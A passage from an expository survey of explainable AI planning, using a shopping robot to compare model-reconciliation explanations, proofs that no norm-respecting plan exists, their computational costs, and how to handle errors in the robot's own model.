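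Then, on the way out, they notice the cash machine and so learn D2. They object again, because the robot could apparently have withdrawn another coin. The minimally monotonic explanation is D1 with D3: there was only one coin, and withdrawing more would have required a card, which the robot did not have. An observer who has been told both has no new reason to object on finding the machine.

In conversation, the robot could hardly mention D3 without revealing D2, since telling people that a cash machine requires a card also tells them that the machine exists. This is harmless here because (0,1) is still the best outcome given D1, D2 and D3 together. Mentioning the machine without saying that it requires a card would make (0,0) the best outcome again.

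The model patch explanation contains all four items, including the paint. The plan patch explanation is empty because the observer correctly understands the robot's three actions, which were picking up the glasses, buying them and leaving. D3 concerns an action the robot never took, and the other differences are facts about the shop or the robot's money. After an empty explanation, the observer still expects (0,0).

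In their book, Sreedharan and colleagues describe a later variant of the plan patch that also covers the actions in one of the observer's best plans. This patch would be empty too, because the observer is already right about how buying a watch works. Someone who complains that a violation was avoidable is objecting to something the robot did not do, so an explanation limited to the actions it took can easily miss the error.

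| Explanation | Fetch | Shop | Always complete? | Always survives further true corrections? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan patch | 3 statements | None | No | No |
| Minimally complete | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| Minimally monotonic | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Model patch | 3 | 4 | Yes | Yes |

The task can be easier when the observer names a foil. The book gives a version of the condition in which the robot's plan only has to be at least as good as the alternatives the observer has proposed. Suppose another observer knows about the cash machine but not about the card, and asks why the robot did not pay with its two coins. D1 is enough to answer that question, but the observer may then ask why the robot did not withdraw a coin, because that plan remains in their model. A complete explanation would also need D3.

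### Searching from the observer's model

To find a minimally complete explanation, Chakraborti and colleagues use A*, a standard search method that explores the cheapest candidates first. Each candidate is a version of the observer's model with some of its errors corrected:

1. Put the uncorrected model in a queue.
2. Take out the candidate with the fewest corrections.
3. Find the best plan in that model. If the robot's plan is equally good, stop and return the corrections.
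4. Otherwise, create a new candidate for each remaining difference by correcting that difference too. Add any new ones to the queue and return to step 2.

The search takes smaller corrections from the queue before larger ones, so the first correction that works is as small as possible. In the shop, the uncorrected model fails because it contains a plan with outcome (0,0). The search then tries single corrections until it reaches D1, which works. The four differences allow 16 combinations of corrections, but the search tests at most five.

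The search is faster still if, among candidates of equal size, the program first tries corrections that involve the robot's plan or the best plan in the current candidate model. A correction that involves neither plan cannot change which of the two is better. In the shop, the expected plan spends the second coin, so the program would try D1 before the cash machine or the paint. With norms, the program would also have to treat any fact that appears in a norm as relevant, because changing such a fact may change the number of violations without affecting any action.

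### Searching from the robot's model

The same procedure can't find a minimally monotonic explanation, because it can establish that D1 is complete but not that D1 will remain complete when the observer learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore start this search from the robot's model and put the observer's errors back. They look for the largest group of errors that the robot can leave uncorrected. The robot's plan must stay optimal even if the observer later corrects some of those errors and not others.

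In the shop, the search goes as follows:

1. Start with all four differences corrected. The best outcome is (0,1).
2. Restore each error separately. With D1 restored, the observer again believes in a second coin. With D3 restored, they believe anyone can use the machine without a card. Either error makes (0,0) possible. Restoring D2 or D4 does not.
3. Discard every group that contains D1 or D3.
4. Restore D2 and D4 together. The best outcome is still (0,1).

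The robot must explain D1 and D3 but can leave D2 and D4 uncorrected. The search tests six of the 16 combinations, but not the one that corrects only D1, which is the minimally complete explanation. Leaving D3 uncorrected is harmless only while the observer does not know about the cash machine, and a monotonic explanation must still hold if the observer learns about it.

Discarding groups in this way saves a lot of work. Chakraborti and colleagues ran their program on four problems, each with ten differences and so 1,024 combinations. The program examined 128, 64, 32 and 32 of them.

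### The cost of searching in 2017

Each test in these searches is itself a planning problem, because the program must establish that no better plan exists. Sreedharan and colleagues proved in 2022 that deciding whether an explanation with k corrections exists is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to a problem in the better-known class NP, but checking a proposed explanation is hard because it requires ruling out every better plan. Their proof covers plans whose actions all have the same cost, and does not deal with norms.

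*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* describes another obstacle for robots whose models combine discrete choices with continuous quantities, such as battery charge. Optimal planning for such systems is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. The paper also questions whether explanations need optimal plans.

Chakraborti and colleagues measured the cost of their searches in 2017 on three standard planning domains. To create the person's model, they randomly deleted preconditions and effects from the actions in the robot's. In BlocksWorld, where a robot arm stacks blocks, they made ten such changes. A model patch explanation therefore had ten items, and the other explanations were shorter:

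| BlocksWorld problem | Plan patch | Minimally complete | Minimally monotonic | Seconds to find minimally complete | Seconds to find minimally monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 18.9 | 1,100.8 |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 126.6 | 585.9 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 11.7 | 305.3 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 73.3 | 308.6 |

The minimally complete explanations left out at least seven of the ten differences. The plan patches were longer than these explanations in every case, yet were not guaranteed to make the plan look optimal. Trying relevant corrections first also sped up the search for the minimally complete explanation, from 34.7 seconds to 11.7 on the third problem.

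Monotonicity added one to three items to the correction in BlocksWorld and none in the other two domains. In Logistics, a package-transport domain, the monotonic search was faster, taking 8.6 to 13.7 seconds, compared with 71.4 to 100.4 for the other search. Almost every error in Logistics was enough to spoil the plan, so the program, working from the robot's model, could discard most combinations immediately.

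The time to find a minimally complete explanation rose steeply with the number of differences. In a separate test on BlocksWorld, going from three differences to ten raised it from 2.2 to 48.4 seconds on one problem and from 18.2 to 6,849.9 seconds on another. The longest time is almost two hours, which is too long for someone waiting for an answer about a watch.

Chakraborti and colleagues also tried a faster test. It accepts a correction if the robot's plan works in the corrected model, every action in the plan serves a purpose there, and either the plan's total action cost has fallen or the plan the person expected no longer works. This avoids searching for the best plan, but it can stop too early. On two Logistics problems, it returned three corrections where a complete explanation needed five, in 36.4 seconds instead of about 100.

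In the shop example, this would happen if the observer already knew about the cash machine but not the card. D1 would rule out the plan of paying with two coins, so the test that needs less computation would accept D1, but the observer could still find a violation-free plan that used the machine.

### Faster methods since then

Vasileiou, Previti and Yeoh (2020), in *On Exploiting Hitting Sets for Model Reconciliation*, replaced the search through models with logical proof. They write each model as a list of statements. Their program looks for the fewest statements from the robot's list that the observer must add to prove that no better plan exists. When an attempt fails, the program finds a set of statements that every successful explanation must draw from. It then tries again with the smallest hitting set, which is the smallest selection that includes at least one statement from each set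 found so far.

Their worked example uses abstract letters, but it can describe another observer in the shop. This one knows that the robot had no second coin, and the robot wants to prove that the watch had to stay behind. Its model contains five relevant statements:

1. Either the watch stays behind or the robot pays for it.
2. Paying for the watch takes a second coin.
3. There is no second coin.
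4. Paying for the watch requires that nobody has reserved it.
5. Somebody has reserved it.

The observer starts with only statement 3, which does not prove the conclusion. The program works out that any successful explanation must contain statement 2 or statement 4, so it tries 2. That fails, and the program finds that statement 1 is also necessary. It then tries 1 and 2 together, and with statement 3 these prove that the watch had to stay behind. An explanation based on the reservation would also have proved this, but the robot would have had to convey three statements (1, 4 and 5) instead of two.

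Vasileiou and colleagues treat their smallest explanation as equivalent to a minimally complete one. In the shop with four differences, however, their method would have to return D1 together with D3. For planning problems, it builds the proof only from statements in the robot's model, and the absence of a cash machine in the shop is not among them. Adding more statements from that model can't invalidate the proof, so this explanation would still hold after the machine was discovered.

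They compared their program with an older one by Chakraborti and colleagues on 12 problems, damaging the person's model in several ways. When they deleted several preconditions and effects from every action, the older program finished none of the 12 within 25 minutes, while the new one solved each within 136.5 seconds. When they deleted every precondition, one Logistics problem took the older program 271 seconds and the new one 0.2. But when they deleted only one precondition and one effect from each action, the older program solved the hardest BlocksWorld problem in 9.5 seconds, and the new one needed 125.

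The newest approach, from *Compiling Model Reconciliation Explanation Problems into Stackelberg and FOND Planning Problems* (Sreedharan and Bercher, 2026), turns the task into a planning problem for two agents, a leader and a follower. The leader picks at most k corrections to the observer's model and then carries out the robot's plan in the corrected model. The follower acts as an imagined objector and wins if the plan fails or if it can find a shorter one that reaches the goal. If the follower cannot win, the leader's corrections are an explanation. Existing planners can directly solve this kind of problem, which is called Stackelberg planning.

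They also tried a version for fully observable non-deterministic (FOND) planners, which handle actions with several possible results. This version represents every shorter sequence of actions as a possible outcome and requires that none reach the goal.

Both versions assume that the two models differ only in their starting states. Sreedharan and Bercher show that this is no real restriction, because a marker fact in the starting state can switch any precondition or effect on or off. For example, D3 would become the starting fact "this machine requires a card", and withdrawal would have the card as a precondition only when that fact is true.

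They tested these methods on 100 problems from four domains, each with five random changes to the starting state and a limit of 30 minutes. They compared them with the hitting-set program and with blind search, which tries all small corrections before larger ones without any guidance. The Stackelberg version and blind search solved all 100 problems, the hitting-set program solved 70 and the FOND version 18. Speed depended heavily on the problem, as these average times in seconds show:

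| Problem set | Stackelberg | Hitting sets | Blind search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld 3 | 6.18 | 2.76 | 10.87 |
| Driverlog 3 | 19.48 | 454.71 | 50.35 |
| Rover 1 | 0.99 | 10.95 | 3.07 |
| Zenotravel 4 | 326.96 | None solved | 37.04 |

Blind search was the fastest method on 10 of the 20 problem sets. Sreedharan and Bercher attribute this to short explanations, which averaged between 1 and 3.6 corrections across the sets. Ten differences allow 1,024 combinations of corrections, but only 56 of them contain two or fewer. A search that tries small combinations first can finish early if one of them works.

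These times are not directly comparable with those from 2017, because the problems, the kinds of difference and the computers all changed. But they suggest that several methods can now handle a complaint based on one or two false beliefs, though some of the times above would still be too long for a conversation. None of these programs compares plans by violation cost, so a shopping robot would need to test for a plan that breaks fewer or less important norms instead of a shorter plan.

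### Choosing among equally small corrections

There may be more than one smallest correction. Suppose the robot has admitted to having one coin. The observer knows that the cash machine requires a card, but wrongly believes that the robot has one and that the machine is working. Withdrawing a coin would need both a card and a working machine, so correcting either belief rules it out. "I have no card" and "the machine is out of order" are each minimally complete and minimally monotonic.

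The search has no basis for ranking one above the other. The program of Chakraborti and colleagues picks at random among candidates that its ordering rule ranks equally. People may still prefer one, and Sreedharan and colleagues cite a study in which participants interpreted logically equivalent explanations differently.

One remedy is to give each correction e a weight w(e) and to minimize the total

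Σ w(e), summed over the corrections e in E

instead of counting corrections. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that their algorithm works unchanged with such weights, and Vasileiou and colleagues propose a similar extension for hitting sets. The weights could reflect plausibility. An observer who has just watched another customer use the machine will be hard to convince that it is out of order. The robot could give that correction a weight of 3 and the missing card a weight of 1, and would then mention the card.

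The robot still has to get the weights from somewhere. Caglar, Belhaj and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Fix Issues with Reasoning Models?*, asked language models which changes to a planning model were most reasonable. The changes had to make an unsolvable problem solvable or make a given plan work, and the study did not test explanations. The researchers had decided in advance which changes counted as reasonable. In a travel problem, for example, they counted a new bus service as reasonable between neighboring cities but not between distant ones.

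In one arrangement, Caglar and colleagues had the language model rank up to 20 changes, then used a conventional search to look for the combination that worked with the lowest total penalty. They gave each change a larger penalty than all the higher-ranked changes combined, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. This puts plausibility ahead of brevity, because three changes with penalties of 1, 2 and 4 total 7, which beats a single change with a penalty of 8. A robot that weighted its corrections this way would not be looking for the shortest explanation.

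When the task was to make a given plan work, ranking by GPT-4 followed by search solved 375 of 563 problems, and 278 of those solutions were reasonable. GPT-4 alone solved 493, but only 264 of its solutions were reasonable. On the unsolvable problems, the combination found fewer solutions than GPT-4 alone, and fewer reasonable ones. GPT-4 is now an old model, so these figures are weak evidence of how well a current one would rank the changes.

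Model reconciliation would also give the language model an easier task. Caglar and colleagues' system had to choose among changes that might or might not be sensible in the real world. For a robot explaining itself, the language model would rank only the actual differences between the robot's model and the observer's. A poor ranking could lead the robot to choose an unconvincing or needlessly long explanation, but as long as the search applied the completeness test, the explanation could not include a statement that the robot's own model contradicts.

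## Showing that no plan keeps every norm

An observer who has heard that the robot had only one coin may still feel sure that it could have brought home both objects honestly, even if the observer has no particular plan in mind. To convince this observer, the robot has to show that every plan breaks a norm.

### Unavoidable and least bad

Saying that a violation was unavoidable is a weaker claim than saying that the robot chose the least bad one. In the shop, "unavoidable" means that no plan has the outcome (0,0), with no thefts and no items missing. This does not depend on how anyone ranks the norms, so the robot can show it without mentioning priorities or weights. But it does little to justify what the robot did, because a robot that had walked out with both objects without paying could truthfully say the same thing.

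To show that its violation was the least bad, the robot must also defend its ranking of the norms. An observer who ranks the errand first can accept that (0,0) was impossible and still think the robot should have taken the watch. If the robot argues for the two claims separately, it can find out which one the observer rejects.

The robot can also say which norms clash. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning system that explains conflicts among goals, including goals about the whole course of a plan. The system looks for minimal unsolvable subsets, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, though dropping any one goal makes the others in the set achievable. It also looks for minimal correction sets, which are sets of goals that must all be dropped for the remaining goals to be achievable; dropping only some of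 them is not enough. In the paper's example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match. Cooking and the match both fall in the evening, so these two goals form the unsolvable subset, and dropping either one resolves the conflict.

In the shop example, the unsolvable subset contains three norms: steal nothing, bring the glasses and bring the watch. The robot could satisfy any two of them, so there are three correction sets of one norm each, and the robot gave up the watch. These sets show the observer what the options were, but not whether the robot picked the right one. For a robot with dozens of norms, finding the unsolvable subset would also narrow the dispute to the few that conflict.

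### Writing norms into the planning problem

Knowing which norms clash does not tell the observer why they clash. In *Why Couldn't You do that?*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019) developed a method for explaining why a problem has no plan. They designed it for advice, meaning restrictions a user places on the plan, but norms restrict plans in the same way. Their experiments did not involve norms, so the shop example here is only an illustration.

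The robot must first express its norms in a form that a planner can use. Since norms can concern a whole course of action and a goal describes only how a plan ends, Sreedharan and colleagues use a finite automaton, a simple device that reads a plan one action at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Some states count as accepting, and a plan satisfies the restriction if the automaton finishes in one of them. If the robot leaves the shop only once, a single automaton with three states covers both norms:

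| State | When the automaton enters it |
|---|---|
| In the shop | At the start |
| Norms kept | The robot leaves with both objects, having paid for both |
| Norm broken | The robot leaves in any other way |

Only "norms kept" is accepting. The system then copies the automaton into the planning model. It adds one fact for each state and makes "in the shop" true at the start. It also splits the action of leaving into versions that switch these facts according to what the robot is holding and has paid for. Finally, it adds "norms kept" to the goal. If M is the old model, σ(M) the new one and L the set of action sequences that the automaton accepts, then

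Plans(σ(M)) = Plans(M) ∩ L

A plan therefore works in the new model exactly when it worked before and keeps both norms. This extends the model restriction that the robot used earlier to test a foil, so that it covers rules about a whole course of action. Sreedharan and colleagues show that a suitable automaton exists for any restriction if plans have a maximum length, and that restrictions in temporal logic can be expressed as automata.

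In the robot's model of the shop, σ(M) has no plans. A complete search can establish this, and some existing planners output a certificate of unsolvability that a separate program can check. Such a certificate might reassure someone who suspects a bug in the planner, but Sreedharan and colleagues point out that it suits automatic checking better than human understanding. It would cover the robot's whole model without showing that the observer was wrong about the money.

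### Adding detail until no plan is left

The next step is to find facts that make the problem unsolvable for the observer too. Sreedharan and colleagues assume that the observer has a simplified version of the robot's model. They simplify the model by deleting a fact everywhere it occurs in the starting state, the goal, and the preconditions and effects of actions. Deleting a precondition can only make an action easier to carry out, so every plan that works in the detailed model also works in the simplified one, which may also allow plans that fail in the detailed model.

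Deleting different selections of facts gives a family of models, which they call an abstraction lattice. The full model is at the bottom and the simplest models are at the top. Suppose again that the shop has a cash machine that requires a card, and that the robot has one coin and no card. The facts about money and about the card can each be present or absent:

| Details in the model | A violation-free plan |
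|---|---|
| Neither | Buy both objects, since nothing limits purchases |
| Card only | Buy both objects, since nothing limits purchases |
| Money only | Buy one object, withdraw a coin, buy the other |
| Money and card | None |

The observer expects a violation-free plan, so their model could be any of those in the first three rows. The robot does not need to know which. It starts from the simplest model, M₀, and searches for a set of facts E that leaves no violation-free plan when added to M₀. The observer's model M^H contains at least as much detail as M₀, and this remains true after both have gained E. Since more detail can only remove plans,

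Plans(M^H + E) ⊆ Plans(M₀ + E) = ∅

An explanation that works for the simplest model therefore works for every more detailed model in the lattice. In the shop, E must include both the money and the card. *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019), the published version of the same work, assigns each fact a penalty for communicating it and looks for the set that works with the lowest total penalty.

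Because the robot doesn't know the observer's model, it sometimes says more than it needs to. Someone who has never noticed the cash machine would be satisfied to hear about the money alone, which is their minimally complete explanation. But the longer answer, like a monotonic explanation, would still satisfy them if they learned more later.

The assumption that the observer's model is a simplification of the robot's is strong. An observer who believes there is a second coin has a false belief, not a missing detail. Here the difference doesn't matter, because telling them how much money there was corrects the belief. An observer who thinks the shop lets customers pay later is harder to help. Their model contains an action that the robot's model lacks, and deleting facts from the robot's model cannot produce it. The robot's explanation about the money and the card would count as a proof in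 its own model, but the observer would still see an honest way to get the watch.

### Naming the first landmark out of reach

Even people who have the right facts may not see why those facts rule out every plan. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore add a landmark, a condition that every successful plan must make true at some point. Their opening example is an automated taxi that refuses to collect a user and three friends. Any plan for the trip must have three passengers in the car at some point, and a new city rule limits the taxi to two. The system can name the landmark and tell the user about the rule.

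A landmark is a condition that holds at some point in every plan. When a model has no plans, every condition meets that definition, so the landmarks are uninformative. The system therefore takes its landmarks from a slightly simpler model that still has plans, then tests them in the more detailed one. To test a landmark, it adds facts that record which landmarks the plan has reached and in what order, then runs a planner with that landmark as the goal. The earliest landmark that the planner cannot reach becomes part of the explanation.

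In a shop without a cash machine, the robot can take its landmarks from the model that leaves out money. In every violation-free plan in that model, the robot must hold both objects at some point and must have paid for both before leaving. When money is added back, the robot can still pick up both objects, but it can't reach a state in which it has paid for both. It could then say, "I had one coin and each object cost one, so there was no way to pay for both." This answer gives the fact that the simpler model left out and the landmark that the fact makes unreachable. The published version has a similar example, in which a rover can't collect a rock sample. The operator learns which paths the rover can't cross, and that it therefore can never get to the rock.

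This only works if the program looks for combinations of facts. "Has paid for the glasses" and "has paid for the watch" are each reachable, but not together. A program that checked only single facts would find each one reachable and could report only that the final goal was unreachable, which the observer has already heard.

The choice of simpler model also affects the answer. In the shop with the cash machine, the robot could take its landmarks from the model that includes money but omits the card. In that model, every violation-free plan requires the robot to get a second coin, so getting one would be the earliest landmark out of reach. "I had no way to get another coin" would probably be a better answer for someone who had thought of the machine.

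### What people preferred, and how long it took

Sreedharan and colleagues recruited about 120 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare kinds of explanation. Participants read a dialogue in which Bob presents a plan for moving a package and Alice asks for an alternative that turns out to be impossible. They then chose which explanation they would prefer Bob to give.

In one part of the study, 39 of 45 participants passed a control question. Their options were the unreachable landmark alone, the landmark with one example of a failed plan, or a list of three failed plans. The two options that named the landmark received 94.8% of the choices, including 51.28% for the landmark alone. The other part had 75 participants and 60 valid responses. It replaced the list with a single failed plan, so all three options were short. In this part, 75.4% chose an option that named the landmark, including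 44.2% who chose the landmark with the example.

Two of the three options in each part counted as favorable, so people choosing at random would have picked one of them about 67% of the time. The preference for brevity is far above that level, but the preference for landmarks is close enough to it that, with 60 people, the gap could easily be chance. The study asked onlookers which explanation they liked, but did not test whether they understood afterward why the alternative was impossible, or believed that it was.

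Sreedharan and colleagues measured computing time on five standard planning domains, with five problems in each. They made every problem unsolvable by forbidding plans from reaching one of its landmarks. They then compared a system that knew the person's model with one that had to explain the problem for a whole lattice of possible models:

| Domain | Model changes explained, person's model unknown | Seconds, model unknown | Seconds, model known |
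|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Blocksworld | 11.6 | 8.1 | 14.8 |
| Satellite | 6.5 | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| Depots | 13 | 20.2 | 44.9 |
| Rover | 3.8 | 365.3 | 338.9 |

When the system did not know the person's model, its explanations were about the same length, and it sometimes took less time because it did more of its testing in simpler models. Some explanations contained twelve or thirteen changes to preconditions and effects, which would be a lot to take in during a conversation, even with a landmark to sum them up.

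### Refuting plans one at a time

A robot that moves through real space must also account for continuous quantities such as battery charge. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* presents a method for such robots, first published in 2023, that goes through the plans in the observer's model and refutes each one. In the main example, a robot must carry a box to a goal cell in a warehouse divided into cells. The robot starts with 10 units of charge and uses 2 per cell, or 4 where there is spilled oil. The observer does not know about the oil or some of the obstacles.

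The system handles each route the observer might expect as follows:

1. It ignores the battery and checks whether the route exists on the robot's map. If a cell is blocked, it reports the earliest impossible move and deletes that move from the observer's map.
2. If the route exists, it checks whether the battery would last according to the observer's own beliefs. If not, the observer has no reason to expect this route, and the system drops it.
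3. If the observer would expect the route to work, the system checks it against the robot's figures. It writes the route as a set of linear equations and inequalities, then finds a smallest group of them that contradict one another. This group points to the stretch of the route where the plan fails.

In the example, the observer expects a route through cell 20, which is blocked. After learning this, they expect another route around the obstacle and past the charging station. That route crosses two oily cells, and the battery runs out before the robot can recharge. The system then skips every other route that contains the same stretch, and continues until the observer's model has no routes left.

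The number of routes grows very quickly with the length allowed. These are the results for the three warehouse problems:

| Problem | Maximum length | Routes in the observer's model | Impossible moves | Stretches that fail | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 64 | 1 | 55 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 15 | 98,862 | 3 | 41,513 | 13,119.2 |
| 2 | 10 | 38 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 15 | 57,694 | 3 | 3,476 | 2,837.0 |
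| 3 | 10 | 262 | 3 | 56 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 15 | 21,836 | 3 | 3,226 | 677.7 |

The 12 runs, including some on a water tank, took 1,387 seconds on average. Nearly all of that time came from the three runs with a maximum length of 15, and none of the others took more than 3.4 seconds. Explaining a single route took about 0.2 seconds on average, so the method is much faster at explaining why the robot didn't take a particular route than at showing that no route would have worked. In the largest run, the complete explanation would also contain more than 41,000 items, too many for anyone to use.

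The result covers only plans up to the chosen length, because the problem is undecidable when length is unlimited. Raising the limit can add a lot of computing time. For a question about a simple car, a different technique in the same work took 541 seconds to rule out plans of up to 10 steps and 4,011 seconds for up to 13. A robot that relies on such a proof should say that no plan within the limit kept every norm.

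In *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems*, Sarwar and Ray (2025) extend the idea of landmarks to hybrid systems. Their method breaks the task into smaller problems that any plan would have to solve. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* explains that the program lists the possible routes without considering the battery and finds the longest sequence of places that all of them share. The program then takes the battery into account and looks for the earliest of these places that the robot can't reach. In an example with a rover on a five-by-five grid, every route passes through the same eight cells, and the rover doesn't have enough battery to reach the sixth, so the explanation can name that cell instead of giving a long list of failed routes.

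### Excuses

A robot can also explain an impossible task by saying what would have made it possible. Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues call this an excuse in *Coming Up with Good Excuses* (2010). In their example, a household robot cannot tidy the kitchen because the door is locked, and it could say it would have managed if the door had been open. An excuse changes facts in the starting state or adds objects, such as a new key. It may not change a fact that directly contributes to the goal, because a robot could then excuse itself by supposing the kitchen was already tidy.

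They also exclude dropping goals, because people would not usually accept that as an excuse. So if the robot's norms are part of its goal, as in the automaton above, "I could have done it with a second coin" qualifies, but "I could have done it if theft were allowed" does not.

Göbelbecker and colleagues set three standards for excuses. An acceptable excuse contains no unnecessary changes. A good excuse also identifies the underlying cause, if there is one. In the shop with the cash machine, a second coin would have been enough, but the robot could have obtained that coin itself with a card, so the missing card is the better excuse. If each change is given a weight, a perfect excuse is a good one with the lowest total weight.

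A planner can find excuses if it is given extra actions that change the starting facts. It can use these only before its ordinary actions, and they carry such a high penalty that it uses as few as it can. A fast search that did not guarantee the lowest penalty found most excuses within seconds. On one transport problem, it took 1.1 seconds to find an excuse with a penalty of 5.5, while a search for the lowest penalty took almost 20 minutes and found one with a penalty of 3.5.

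An excuse is useful for next time, because the user learns from it to give the robot a card, but it may not resolve the present dispute. The program searches only the robot's model, so the change it finds might have nothing to do with what the observer got wrong. Suppose the observer believes that the robot had a card. "I could have bought both with a second coin" is true, but they will reply that the robot should have withdrawn one. Sreedharan and colleagues similarly argue that in complex tasks an excuse may not be enough for a person to understand why no plan existed.

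### When refuting one plan is enough

If the observer asks about one particular plan, the robot may only need to explain why that plan fails. Sreedharan and colleagues treat this as a special case of their method, in which the restriction allows a single plan. Whether the explanation ends the dispute depends on how many other plans fail for the same reason. If there was only one coin, every plan that spends two fails, whatever order the robot buys the objects in. But if the robot explains that cell 20 is blocked, the observer can still suggest a route that avoids it.

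The robot can check this before it speaks by applying the completeness test to its estimate of the observer's model. If another violation-free plan remains, the observer will probably think of it too, so the robot should either mention what rules that plan out or name a landmark that covers both plans.

Fouilhé and colleagues note that an explanation of why a proposal fails may rest on assumptions the user doubts, so clearing up one problem can take several exchanges. In the shop, the observer might accept that two purchases needed two coins and then ask why the robot set out with only one. But the robot may not hear every such doubt. In a pilot study by Fouilhé and colleagues, people without planning experience often struggled to put their questions into words, and asked only a narrow range of them.

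## When the robot's own model is wrong

The corrections and proofs described so far all start from the robot's model, so they are only as reliable as that model. Suppose the user had left a voucher in the robot's basket that would have paid for the watch, but the robot didn't notice it. The robot bought the glasses with its one coin, came home without the watch, and explains that it couldn't pay for both. The user, who knows about the voucher, is right that the robot could have kept every norm.

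### The assumption that the robot is right

Researchers usually assume that the robot's model is correct. Vasileiou and colleagues justify this by arguing that the explanation comes from the robot's perspective, and a robot can reasonably think its own model is accurate. Under this assumption, any belief the person holds that conflicts with the model counts as false. Zhang and Zakershahrak (2019) add, in a footnote to *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*, that a robot that knew its model was incorrect should already have updated it.

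These reasons explain why a robot plans with the model it has, but that model may still be wrong. A robot may have no reason to doubt its model until someone objects to its plan, which is also when it has to start explaining. Zhang and Zakershahrak mention that an explanation may lead to an error report if the robot's model turns out to be wrong, but their definition of an explanation allows changes only to the person's model.

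In the shop example, this assumption leads the robot to contradict the observer's one useful belief. The minimally complete explanation is "there is no voucher in the basket", which is false. The search selects the observer's belief in the voucher because it makes the violation look avoidable, and the violation was avoidable.

The stronger guarantees don't protect against errors in the robot's model. A minimally monotonic explanation survives all further corrections that are true in that model. A certificate of unsolvability can be free of mistakes and still describe a shop trip with an empty basket when the real basket isn't empty. If the observer trusts the robot and accepts the correction, both are now wrong, and neither has a reason to check the basket.

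### Three kinds of robot error

A robot can be wrong about a fact, be wrong about how an action works, or be right about both but miss a plan that its model allows. Each error needs a different check.

| Error | Example in the shop | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | The robot thinks the basket is empty | The observer names a particular thing in a particular place, or the robot's last reading is old | Look again, or ask someone else who was there |
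| Wrong description of an action | The robot thinks the till takes only coins | An action has an unexpected result, or a person succeeds at something the model rules out | Try the step where failure is harmless, or ask the cashier |
| Missed plan | The robot knows about the voucher, but its planner stopped too early | The observer's plan works in the robot's own model | Step through the observer's plan, then search longer |

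It makes sense for the robot to check first whether it missed a plan, because stepping through a single plan takes little computation and no new information. If the plan works and breaks no norm, the robot can concede without having to go and inspect anything.

If the plan fails, the robot can look for evidence that its model is wrong. One source of evidence is its own record of the trip. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) describes execution as normal when

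s_c = γ(s₀, π[≤ a_c])

Here s_c is the state the robot observes after its latest action a_c, and the right-hand side is the state its model predicts after following plan π from the starting state s₀ through a_c. A mismatch means that something in the model is wrong. If the robot checked the relevant facts just before acting, the error is more likely to be in the model's description of the action.

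This test would miss the error about the voucher, because the robot picked up the glasses, paid and left, and every step turned out as predicted. An error can keep the robot from finding a better plan without affecting the plan it carries out, so the observer's complaint may be the only sign of the error.

Errors in action descriptions show the same imbalance. A description that is too loose lets the planner propose impossible steps, and the error shows up when the robot tries them. In *Automated Generation of Robotic Planning Domains from Observations* (2021), a robot learned to stack cubes from demonstrations. In its model, reaching for a cube made that cube graspable, and reaching for a second one left the first graspable too. The planner therefore sometimes had the robot reach for two cubes in a row and then take the first, which was by then out of reach. Eight of 60 plans failed for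 this reason, and adding the rule that only one object is graspable at a time fixed all eight.

An action description that is too strict causes no such failures, because the planner avoids the action. If a robot's model lists only coins as payment at the till, the robot will never offer a voucher and so never learn that the till accepts vouchers. These are the dangerous errors for a robot that claims a violation was unavoidable, because its model may have ruled out an action that would have avoided the violation.

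The robot's model may also lack a whole concept. *Domain Concretization from Examples* (Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang, 2020) describes a robot that delivers objects from a 3D printer and has no concept of temperature. When a worker applies coolant to a hot object before delivering it, the step looks unnecessary in the robot's model. The program infers that a concept is missing when a person's plan fails in the robot's model or is less efficient than the robot's best plan. It then adds as few new facts as it can, keeps several candidate models, and looks for a plan that works in as many of them as possible. The method assumes that the robot already knows every action, so it would not help a robot that has no action for paying by voucher, even if the robot could see the voucher.

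When a robot may have missed a plan, whether a longer search could still find one depends on how the earlier search ended. *Synthesizing Robust Plans under Incomplete Domain Models* (2011) reports "no plan found within the time limit" separately from "provably no plan", and a robot can keep the same record.

### Why the robot should not give way at once

If the robot adopted whatever an observer told it, it would fix its error about the voucher but pick up new errors. For example, if an observer misremembered handing over two coins, the robot's plan would fail at the till on the next trip. Two observers with conflicting memories could each change the robot's model in turn.

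The norm forbids the robot from leaving with an object it has not bought. Someone can get the robot to steal without changing this norm by persuading it that an object on the shelf already counts as bought.

Methods that learn from people often assume that the people are right. Sharma and colleagues assume that their human teacher knows the complete model and acts optimally. That assumption is plausible for a skilled worker demonstrating a task, but less so for someone who complains about the robot and was not in the shop.

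The robot can withdraw its claim without adopting the observer's. "I have no record of a voucher, but I haven't checked the basket" is true no matter who is right, and it commits the robot only to checking the basket.

### Repairing the robot's model

Before it can check anything, the robot has to work out what would have to be true for the observer's plan (the foil) to succeed. Model repair does this by assuming the foil should work and searching for the smallest change to the robot's own model that makes it work. Model reconciliation instead corrects the observer's model to fit the robot's plan.

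*Towards Automated Modeling Assistance* (Lin, Grastien and Bercher, 2023) presents a method to help people who write planning models find their mistakes. The basic version can change an action by removing a precondition, adding a fact that the action makes true, or removing a fact that it makes false. The program looks for the smallest set of changes because a large one always exists. It could delete every precondition in the plan and have the last action achieve the whole goal, but this would not help the modeler find the mistake.

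The program finds the set as follows:

1. Apply the current set of changes, which is empty at first, and step through the plan.
2. If the plan works, stop and return the changes.
3. Otherwise, find the first action that cannot happen and one of its unmet preconditions.
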